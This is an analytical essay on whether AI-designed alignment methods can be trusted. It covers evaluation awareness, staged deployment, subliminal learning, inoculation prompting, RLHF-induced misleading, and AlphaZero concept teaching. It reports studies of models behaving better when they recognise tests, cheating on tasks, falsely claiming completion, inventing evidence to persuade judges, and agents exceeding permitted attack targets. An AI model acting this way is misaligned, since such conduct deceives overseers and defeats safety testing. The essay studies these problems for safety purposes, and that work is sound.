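Whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test matters more than how often it recognises one. A model that recognised every test could still be tested reliably if it behaved the same way in real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on what the models do.

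Other experiments have found that awareness of being tested affects how models behave. Hobbhahn reports that removing this awareness made a model misbehave covertly more often, and that adding it had the opposite effect. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the result was "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", according to the system card, as quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic also offers an innocent interpretation, that asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots attempts at misuse.

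The change can also be abrupt. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of two successive Claude models in a setting that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line that said it was part of a benchmark. Adding the line cut Fable 5.1's cheating rate only from 57% to 53%, but cut Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

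Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse as well as better. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did better in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The test results depended on what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they guessed correctly that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the data, presumably because they mistook the warnings for those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the tests to real cases only approximately.

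So developers can't assume that the real failure rate is only a little above the measured one. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* recounts that Apollo, an outside evaluator, could not complete its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because evaluation awareness made the results too hard to interpret.

More realistic tests are much harder for a model to tell from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled about 99% or more of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones. For ordinary chat, then, developers can come close to a test that the model can't recognise.

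*The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* (2026) describes a limit to testing. Testers must restrict the harm that an untrusted model could do, but a useful deployment has to give the model some power to affect the world, and therefore to do harm. A capable scheming model could look for that difference, and would only need to recognise a few situations in which it really had power. Measuring the model's awareness of being tested has the same problem, because researchers would need to know how it behaves in real deployment before they deploy it. They could compare its behaviour in a fake test and a fake deployment, but a clever enough model could recognise both as tests.

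### Errors that surface after deployment

Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 forced physicists to give up the mistaken idea of a luminiferous aether, and the long delay did little damage. Bowkis and colleagues think science generally corrects its errors this way, with researchers building on a mistaken idea until later work contradicts it. The process works well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

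Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment "lacks the safe feedback loops" that this process requires. If an overconfident safety assessment leads a developer to deploy a misaligned model, the deployment that exposes the error also causes a disaster. They conclude that AI agents must do the hardest parts of alignment research well the first time.

Research that makes AI systems more capable is easier to test than alignment research. Griffin's note, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a developer who wants an AI system to make money. The developer can have the system trade with pretend money, then with real money, and finally try to raise the value of a company. Each stage gives more direct feedback at a higher risk, but a developer who loses money can usually try again. A developer who deploys a misaligned superintelligence can't adjust its parameters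 and try again after a catastrophe.

The optimists reply that most alignment research doesn't require anyone to do that. In Carlsmith's words, much of it "looks like normal science". The August 2026 study is a good example. Conceptual work is harder to judge, but Carlsmith thinks AI agents could first do a huge amount of empirical work on tools for judging it, such as ways to detect scheming and predict generalisation. At this stage, the agents would need to be only as good as the best human researchers, which is a much easier target than an aligned superintelligence.

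The other half of the reply is staged deployment. A developer can apply a method to a model slightly stronger than the last, give a few people access, watch for faults, and correct them before going further. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which this worked. During limited internal use, a model built for very long tasks misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored access. Both sides can cite this case, because the tests missed the failures but people found them while the damage was still small.

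It is harder to know whether a correction has worked. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a very hard task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* (2026) disputes that the result shows better alignment, partly because Astra may have recognised the test, though the improvement may well be real. OpenAI added a note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

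Some invented numbers show what staged deployment has to achieve. Suppose that a developer trains twenty successors, one after another, and that each has a 2% chance of a dangerous fault that the tests miss. The chance that at least one such fault gets through is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

If limited deployment exposes nine in ten of these faults while people can still correct them, the chance falls to about 4%. But if it stops exposing any from the eleventh successor onwards, because the models are by then capable enough to hide their faults until they have real power, the chance rises again to about 20%. The first ten steps would still have given the developer good reason to trust the process.

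Bowkis and colleagues suspect that something like this could happen. They write that people can now reliably test alignment solutions only on models weaker than humans. These models' misbehaviour, they add, is often easy to catch because the models write out their intentions or deceive clumsily. A small gain in general ability may still bring a large gain in the ability to hide a fault. If peralice's result for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 holds up, the effect of telling a model about a test can go from almost nothing to very large between one version and the next.

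### What evidence would decide between them

Griffin's note traces the dispute to disagreements about how much of what researchers have learned from today's models will still be true of superhuman ones, and about how smoothly models will change. Developers can collect evidence on both questions.

The most useful record would list every serious fault found over many generations of models and the stage at which people found it. The optimists' case would be stronger if nearly all the faults had appeared in tests or limited use, and if forecasts like those of Williams and colleagues stayed accurate as models improved. Finding more and more faults only after full release, or only by looking inside the model, would weaken it.

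Researchers could also plant faults. One team would train a model to misbehave only when it appeared to have real power, and a second team, not told what the fault was, would try to find it by putting the model through a staged deployment. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise for research, in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another tries to catch them. Repeating such exercises with stronger models would show whether people's ability to find faults was improving faster than models' ability to hide them.

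Developers could suppress the internal signs of evaluation awareness in each new model and publish how much its behaviour changes. If the change stayed close to zero while newer models became more aware of being tested, people would have much less reason to worry that models behave well only in tests. They would still have to check that the suppression had worked, since a model might recognise a test in a way the researchers hadn't found.

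These experiments could more easily prove the optimists wrong than prove them right. If planted faults regularly went undetected through staged deployment, it would be reckless to align a successor based on test results alone. It would be encouraging if the second team found every planted fault, but people can plant only the kinds of fault they have already thought of.

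## Whether knowing why a method works helps people foresee its failures

People who demand an explanation expect it to help them foresee failures that tests miss. If explanations rarely do this, demanding one is a needless burden. The written explanations that Mills and colleagues tested did not reliably help GPT-4 predict a model's answers, but each explained a single answer rather than a method. People also widely used some machine learning training techniques before anyone could explain them. For each technique, we can ask what someone who believed the explanation would have expected beyond what tests had already shown, and whether it happened.

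None of the cases here is an alignment method designed by AI, so drawing conclusions about such methods from them requires extrapolation. Batch normalisation and the Lion optimiser improve training, subliminal learning is an unwanted side effect of training, and inoculation prompting is an alignment method that people designed.

### A popular explanation that was wrong

A neural network passes data through a series of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network during training. For each unit in a layer, it takes the values y that the unit produces for a small batch of examples and computes

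$$\hat{y} = \frac{y - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad z = \gamma\hat{y} + \beta$$

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the unit's values across the batch, and the network learns γ and β.

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015. They reasoned that as training changes the early layers, the inputs to the later layers keep shifting, and that steadying those inputs would make training easier. By 2018 most deep learning models used the technique by default, and their reasoning was the most widely accepted explanation of why it worked.

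Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation that batch normalisation helps by making each layer's inputs more stable. They trained three versions of an image-recognition network, one without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with random noise added after each normalisation step. The average and spread of the noise changed at every step of training, so the noisy network's layers had less stable inputs than those of the plain network. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the plain one. Adding the same amount of noise to the plain network stopped it from learning at all.

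They also measured the shift by checking how much the best change to one layer depended on changes to the layers before it. Batch normalisation often increased this dependence, even in networks that it helped.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the training problem smoother. A small change in the parameters then has a more predictable effect on the error, so training can safely take larger steps. If this is right, other ways of rescaling should work too, even if they don't steady the inputs. The researchers tried three, and all performed about as well as batch normalisation. The old explanation would have led people to reject these methods, because they made the inputs shift more than in a network with no rescaling.

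This is a good example of an explanation passing a what-if test, but it did not settle why batch normalization works. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, from the same month, accepted the evidence against the old explanation and proposed a different account, in which the technique helps by letting training adjust the length and direction of the parameters separately.

The mistake seems to have done little harm in the three years before anyone exposed it. People used batch normalisation because it worked, and they could quickly see whether a network was learning. In the small test network, it raised accuracy from 80% to 83%.

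### An optimiser that a program found

Lion comes closer to an AI-designed method, because an automated search found it. An optimiser is the rule by which training changes a model's parameters. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, began with a standard optimiser called AdamW and repeatedly made random changes to its program, keeping a population of about 1,000 variants. They scored the variants on tasks that took up to 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended uses could be more than 10,000 times larger. Some searches went on improving on the small tasks while their programs got worse on larger ones. The researchers therefore put the best candidates through a series of larger tests, then simplified the winner by hand. At each step, Lion changes every parameter x as follows:

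$$u = \text{sign}\big(\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g\big), \qquad x \leftarrow x - \eta\,(u + \lambda x)$$

The gradient g shows which way the error rises, and m is a running average of past gradients. Lion uses only the sign of their combination, so u moves every parameter up or down by the same amount, η. The weight decay term, λx, also pulls each parameter towards zero.

Lion helped set a record on a standard image-recognition test, and Google used it in its search advertising system. Chen, Liang and colleagues found Lion's limits by testing. It probably had no advantage when training used batches of fewer than 64 examples, and it did about as well as AdamW on some very large, high-quality datasets.

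Eight months later, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization*, explained what the rule does. It minimises the error while keeping every parameter within a fixed range:

$$-\frac{1}{\lambda} \leq x \leq \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

If x is greater than 1/λ, then the pull towards zero, λx, is greater than 1. The push u is never larger than 1, so the pull is stronger than the push.

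People could use this explanation to predict things that the earlier tests had not shown. With λ set to 10, every parameter should end up between −0.1 and 0.1, and in a small image network this happened within about 200 steps. Stronger weight decay should also do no harm until the range becomes too narrow to contain the best solution. As expected, Chen, Liu and colleagues found that the final error began to rise only once λ passed a threshold. But the threshold depends on the largest parameter in the best solution, which nobody knows before training. People can therefore foresee that too much weight decay will cause a failure, but they still have to run experiments to find the threshold.

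This explanation is less useful for deciding when to choose Lion over AdamW. Lion's known weaknesses involve batch size and data quality, which have no obvious connection with the range. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) also notes that a similar analysis suggests the same range for AdamW. If so, the range can't explain why Lion sometimes does better.

Sometimes the limit has no effect. Chen, Liang and colleagues trained a language model with 7.5 billion parameters, using an η of 0.0001 and a λ of 0.01, which set the limit at 100. Training took about 100,000 steps, so the pushes could have moved a parameter by at most 10 in total, far below the limit. Lion still did slightly better than an older optimiser on most kinds of test. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves more generally that Lion never reaches its limit if weight decay is weak enough.

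Researchers are still working out when Lion should succeed. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) proves that Lion can converge even when the gradients contain occasional extreme values, apparently the first such guarantee. This result is closer to what a user wants to know, but it came three years after Google put Lion to use. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) still recommends testing optimisers especially carefully across model sizes when a search has found them on small tasks.

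So far the explanation has probably been most useful to people designing new methods. For example, *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) extends the same analysis to Muon, another optimiser.

### A theorem about hidden preferences

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a preference to another through data that seems unrelated to that preference. They called this subliminal learning. For example, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a number, they trained a student model on the lists, and the student often came to prefer owls too. This matters for AI-designed methods in which one model writes training data for another, because people reading the data may not be able to tell what else the second model will learn from it.

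Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, a student that starts with the same parameters as its teacher will move in the teacher's direction when it trains on the teacher's outputs (as described in Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*).

A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose that giving the teacher its preference changed its parameters by a small amount Δ. This changes its output on any input by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how the output responds to each parameter. A student that trains to match the new output takes a step proportional to JᵀJΔ. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change gives

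$$\Delta^{T}(J^{T}J\Delta) = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher and usually moves towards it, whatever the input is about.

If the two models start from different parameters, the calculation no longer applies, so it gives no reason to expect subliminal learning but doesn't rule it out. Cloud and colleagues had not found the effect between models with different starting points, but that didn't prove a shared start was necessary.

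Tang and colleagues tested this on small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. They compared students whose teacher preferred a certain animal with control students whose teacher had no such preference. They counted the students that favoured the animal more than any control did.

| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control | Median rise in probability of the animal, among those students |
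|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same start, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different start, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same start, different training text | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo, different start, same text | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 points |
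| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect was much weaker when models didn't share starting parameters, but it didn't vanish. Among Pythia models that shared neither starting parameters nor data order, the largest rise in probability was 61 points. The OLMo results are also some evidence against the view that starting parameters matter most, because sharing the training text helped slightly more than sharing the starting parameters.

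Other experiments fit the stricter prediction better. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated questions. After training on those answers, a student built on the same model as the teacher improved by 16.8 points on the counting task, while a student built on a different model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

The theorem was therefore a good guide to where the risk is greatest. A developer who used it to choose an unrelated teacher would have made subliminal learning much less likely, but would have been wrong to take it as proof that the teacher was safe and skip testing the student.

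### Explanations that would have misled people

Later explanations of subliminal learning led to worse predictions. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as something like a random network when it writes the numbers. If that is right, the teacher and student must share a starting point, and small changes to the data, such as shuffling the numbers, should destroy the hidden signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect remained. In OLMo models only 5% to 36% did, so the explanation may be more accurate for some models than others.

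Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed subliminal learning to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on to the model instead of changing all its parameters. The add-on's rank sets how much it can change. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. A developer who believed this explanation would expect full training to prevent subliminal learning.

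Knowing why a method works does not always help people foresee its failures. Tang and colleagues produced subliminal learning in a Pythia model with full training rather than LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that the effect's peak at middle LoRA ranks came from the choice of learning rate. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest LoRA add-on named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained student. With far more data, full training could pass on the preference too. The explanation that subliminal learning depends on LoRA would therefore have seemed correct in a small trial, but could have failed when a developer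 scaled the method up.

Feng and colleagues also found that regularisation, a family of techniques that limit how freely training can change a model, made subliminal learning stronger. Such techniques would reasonably be expected to limit side effects, and in earlier research on emergent misalignment, one of them had kept a model trained on narrow bad behaviour from becoming broadly misaligned. Someone who relied on that earlier result and used regularisation to limit subliminal learning would have made the problem worse.

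### An explanation that shows where to look

Inoculation prompting is a way to train a model on data that contains bad behaviour without making the model behave badly in general. During training, the developers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, and they leave it out when people use the model. The hypothesis is that if the instruction already gets the model to produce the behaviour, training will change how the model behaves without the instruction less.

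*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) applies this to training on code with security flaws, which had produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. The main prediction held. Models trained with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every example did not show broad misalignment when people used them without a system prompt, the standing instruction that developers give a model. They also behaved well when the system prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

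The hypothesis also suggests that the model has learned the bad behaviour but connected it with the instruction. If that is right, similar instructions should bring the behaviour back, and they did. The prompt "You are evil" did so fairly easily. Someone who tested the models only under ordinary conditions might have concluded that the misalignment was gone.

But the behaviour returned under prompts that the hypothesis would not obviously lead people to try. Telling the model that it wrote insecure code brought out some broad misalignment, although the prompt didn't mention evil. So did telling it that it wrote *secure* code. A tester going by the hypothesis alone would probably have started with prompts about malice, though the results can be explained afterwards, since all the training examples involved code.

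Subliminal learning can similarly depend on the prompt. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 0.9% under a prompt that called it Qwen. Nief and colleagues traced the effect largely to words that appeared in both training and testing. Although their wider conclusion about LoRA did not hold up, this part of the explanation is useful to testers because it suggests including the training prompts among the tests.

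### When the explanation matters

The effect of a wrong explanation depends on what people use it to justify. The mistaken account of batch normalisation did little damage because nobody needed it to decide whether a network was learning. The LoRA explanation would be more dangerous, because a developer might use it to justify not checking a fully trained model. An AI agent's explanation of its own method could do the same kind of harm if reviewers left out a test because of it.

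| Explanation | What people might have expected from it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation works by steadying each layer's inputs | Disturbing the inputs again removes the benefit | The benefit remained |
| Lion keeps parameters within a fixed range | Too much weight decay raises the error | It did, past a threshold that people had to measure |
| A shared start causes subliminal learning | The effect disappears without one | It became much weaker but sometimes remained |
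| LoRA causes subliminal learning | Full training prevents it | It sometimes occurred anyway |
| Inoculation ties bad behaviour to an instruction | Similar instructions bring the behaviour back | They did, and so did some prompts about code |

Even the better explanations helped people find a likely failure more than they helped them judge how far it extended. People who understood Lion could predict that a threshold existed, but not its value. The theorem indicated which choice of teacher was riskiest but didn't show that the others were safe. If these cases are typical, a developer who can explain an AI-designed method should still test it, using the explanation to choose the tests.

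The cases also suggest that testing an explanation can take few resources. Santurkar and colleagues added noise to a small image network, and the results discredited the standard account of one of the field's most widely used techniques. Anyone with similar equipment could have run the experiment in 2015. If agents develop a method on small models, the resources needed for a comparable experiment would be a poor reason to skip it.

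These cases are too few and too unusual to show how often explanations help. Researchers are more likely to write about a popular explanation that turns out to be wrong than about one that is right and unsurprising. Suppose the explanations of Lion, subliminal learning and inoculation prompting count as successes, and the original account of batch normalisation counts as a failure. Even if these were four random cases, three successes out of four would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with explanations helping anywhere from 19% to 99% of the time. Counting the theorem as a success is also a judgement call, and including the LoRA explanation would lower the success rate.

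People could have worked out most of the predictions in the table from the explanation, but nobody wrote them down in advance. Knowing the result can make an explanation seem more predictive than it was. Also, none of these cases involved a model that might hide its failures.

Researchers could get better evidence from AI-designed methods. The agents in Anthropic's August 2026 study explained each method before trying it. Researchers could take a few hundred of these methods and ask two groups of people to forecast how each would do in new situations. Both groups would see the method and its original scores, but only one would see the agent's explanation. If that group's forecasts had better Brier scores, the explanations would be helping people forecast. A third group could receive explanations that researchers had checked by experiment, to test whether the checking improved forecasts enough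 to justify the effort.

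## Whether people can tell that they have understood, and keep up

Requiring people to understand a method protects nobody if they wrongly believe they understand it, or if agents produce methods faster than people can learn them. Psychologists have studied the first problem for more than twenty years. Mathematicians faced the second in 2026, when AI systems began to write proofs faster than anyone could read them.

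### Zippers and can openers

In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood how 48 things work, including zippers and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people rated their understanding lower after they tried to explain these things. Psychologists call this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

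Later researchers found the illusion in experts as well as novices. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again in three studies with 607 people in total. They also tested whether power makes the illusion worse, which matters if a senior manager makes the final decision about a method. Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on this illusion.

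One possible cause is that "How does this work?" can mean either how to use something or what mechanism makes it work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of somebody who asks the question while pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. An engineer who has run EM posterior twenty times could confuse the two meanings, and may feel that she could explain the method because she knows how to use it.

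Asking an AI agent for help might make this worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up or get from an AI, and that they may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one if they trust its source. If so, the illusion will grow as answers become easier to get.

Rozenblit and Keil's experiment also suggests an easy remedy, since people became more modest about their understanding once they had to write an explanation. A company could require reviewers to write one without the agent's help before they approve a method. Anthropic's researchers, who believed in April 2026 that they could still interpret their agents' work, could have done the same. But the exercise corrects only people's confidence. A reviewer can write a complete explanation and still be wrong, as many researchers were about batch normalisation.

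### Training that rewards convincing answers

Training can make an AI system's answers seem easier to understand than they are, even if nobody intends it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people approve of or, more usually, that an automatic stand-in for human judgement rates highly.

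They trained models with seven billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve difficult problems. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

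| What the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments like those that earlier readers had believed | 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Answers that chat users would probably prefer | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs that passed the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

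People approved of the trained models more, although the models had hardly become more accurate. In the first row, the judges had two answers to choose from and were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

The students checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully as the untrained model's, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But the trained models had become better at getting past such checks. On the reading task, they invented convincing evidence, quoted selectively from the passage, and stopped contradicting themselves. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of these. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was laid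 out clearly enough for the students to find the mistake.

As a result, approval became weaker evidence that an answer was right. Suppose that judges accept 90% of correct answers, and that an answer has an even chance of being correct before anyone judges it. With the figures from the first row, the chance that an approved answer is correct is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.41} \approx 69\% \text{ before training, and } \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.651} \approx 58\% \text{ after it.}$$

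Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from rewarding approval rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Developers who reward agents for explanations that reviewers like should expect those explanations to mislead reviewers too. They could instead reward explanations that correctly predict what happens when someone changes one part of the method and reruns it.

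The sizes of these effects may not carry over to alignment research. The models were small, the judges had only minutes, and nobody tested whether more expert judges would have done better. A team deciding whether to rely on a method could take weeks. But more capable models also mislead people about their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which developers gave models impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily. Bowkis and colleagues expect that to change, because training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

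### Counting the convincing proposals

A more general argument is that most convincing alignment proposals may be wrong. It came up in 2022, when Jan Leike suggested in *A minimal viable product for alignment* that people needn't solve the whole alignment problem at once, because they could build an AI system good enough to help them find better alignment techniques. Readers online asked how people would recognise a good technique when the system offered one.

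One of them answered with made-up numbers. Imagine every possible document of 10,000 bits, which is about 1,250 characters. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them, and perhaps 2²⁰⁰ are alignment proposals that would look promising to a human reviewer. Perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ of those would really work. If a system picks a promising proposal at random, the chance that it works is

$$\frac{2^{100}}{2^{200}} = 2^{-100} \approx 8 \times 10^{-31}$$

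The system needs a separate way of favouring true proposals, because selecting even harder for ones that look promising would not help. On this argument, it needs 100 bits of selection for truth. A test supplies one bit if all the good proposals pass it and half of the bad ones do. If only one bad proposal in a thousand passes, the test supplies about ten bits. Ten tests this strict would be enough to reach even odds, provided they failed independently.

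More careful review would help too, but perhaps not enough. The same reader guessed that 2²⁵⁰ proposals might convince an expert who thought about them for a day, and that 2¹⁵⁰ might convince an expert who thought for five years. Even after five years, the convincing bad proposals would outnumber the good ones by about a million billion to one.

Others objected that the same argument would count against proposals written by people, because most of the documents a person could write to impress a reviewer would also be wrong. Defenders replied that people don't choose at random among impressive documents, because they try to find the truth, know something about how they reached their conclusions, and can explain this to others. A third view was that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the review is short, but soon becomes harder when informed critics have time to look for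 flaws.

Leike doubted that people could recognise every bad proposal on their own. He was more optimistic if AI systems helped them find flaws, and debate is based on the same hope.

Much depends on whether good ideas in alignment are easy to recognise. One participant in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* thought that in mathematics, computer science and physics people recognise robust formulations much more easily than they produce them. Another pointed out that people have also compared alignment to philosophy, where vague concepts make ideas harder to judge. Cryptography seemed to support both sides. Experts can judge a new cipher more easily than invent one, but only because they spent decades learning what attacks to look for. One reader guessed that designing AES, a standard cipher, took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning to recognise a good cipher,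 and nobody has yet proved that AES is secure.

The argument is right that looking convincing is not enough, but it doesn't show how often an agent's proposals will be wrong. That depends on how the agent searches, and no real agent picks at random. The agents in Anthropic's August 2026 study, for example, competed on test scores, not on how well their papers read. Those tests selected partly for truth, at least about the failures they measured. An overall safety assessment has no such score, so a system can more easily write an assessment that is persuasive but wrong.

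### Teaching grandmasters what a machine knows

People can sometimes learn what a machine has discovered, even when nobody knew it before. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes teaching new chess ideas to four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. The ideas came from AlphaZero, a program that learned to play better than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games.

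The researchers began with the program's internal activity, which they searched for patterns that seemed to represent the idea behind a plan. They kept the patterns that contained something absent from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples. They then found chess positions that illustrated each one. The study had three phases:

1. The grandmasters chose moves in positions that illustrated three or four of the ideas.
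2. They saw what AlphaZero would have played in those positions, with part of its calculations.
3. They chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same ideas.

The 2023 preprint of the study reports the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of correct moves:

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Second | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
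| Third | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Fourth | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where it attacked a knight and tempted the opponent to drive it away by pushing a pawn. The bishop then retreated to the natural square. The pawn push weakened the defence around the opponent's king, and in one continuation AlphaZero could then give up its queen and still stand better. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the move "clever". The grandmaster had found none of the four moves based on this idea before the lesson, and two of four afterwards.

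Another lesson, about valuing space over material, failed. One player had found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed some of the reasons for it, and afterwards chose a different move from AlphaZero's in a new position. The players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but rejected it, perhaps because they trusted their usual principles more.

This is encouraging, but the study was small. Together the four players went from 13 to 24 correct moves out of 52, and the fourth player improved by only one move. There was no control group, so the second set of positions may have been easier, or the players may have grown used to the exercise. A move also counted as correct only if AlphaZero would have played it. Most importantly, Schut and colleagues chose ideas that another AI system could learn, so we can't infer from the results how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable.

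Some of AlphaZero's chess knowledge may be teachable because the program and people represent chess in partly similar ways. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) recovered many human chess concepts from the program's internal activity. Language models learn from human writing, so their concepts of alignment may be at least as close to ours. But a chess teacher's skill is easy to check, since a stronger player usually wins. Someone who learns an idea about alignment from an agent may have no comparable evidence that it is right.

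Schut and colleagues tested the players on new positions rather than just asking whether they had understood, which would have been unreliable because of the illusion of explanatory depth. The same design would work well for alignment methods. A company could test its reviewers' understanding of an AI-designed method on cases that the lesson had not covered.

### From a solved problem to a settled theory

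Learning three or four chess ideas took some of the world's best players considerable time. Whether people can keep up with AI research depends on how many such lessons they need, and mathematics offers an early test. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, divides work on a problem into five stages:

1. Someone solves the problem.
2. Someone verifies the solution.
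3. Someone explains it clearly enough for other mathematicians to understand.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. The field works it into its standard theory, often with a better proof than the first one, and teaches it to students.

AI systems have sped up the first two stages most, so proofs can pile up waiting first for verification and then for a readable explanation, a referee, or a place in the theory. Tao calls this "proof indigestion". He thinks authors and their tools can't complete the fourth stage by themselves, because it depends on other people. The fifth stage is the slowest and, in his view, the most valuable.

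A project called First Proof tested how well AI systems manage the early stages. Working mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but whose solutions had never appeared online. Four AI systems, using models publicly available in May 2026, tried the problems, and experts refereed the answers for correctness and clarity. Tao reports that seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Attempting each problem cost tens to hundreds of dollars. A mathematician using only one of the four systems might have solved fewer. The experts also had to work out which solutions were good.

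Tao warns that a proof can be so polished that its hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. He also finds that AI systems often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new and interesting ones. People writing proofs tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which readers can use to see where to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered a paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he later sought them out.

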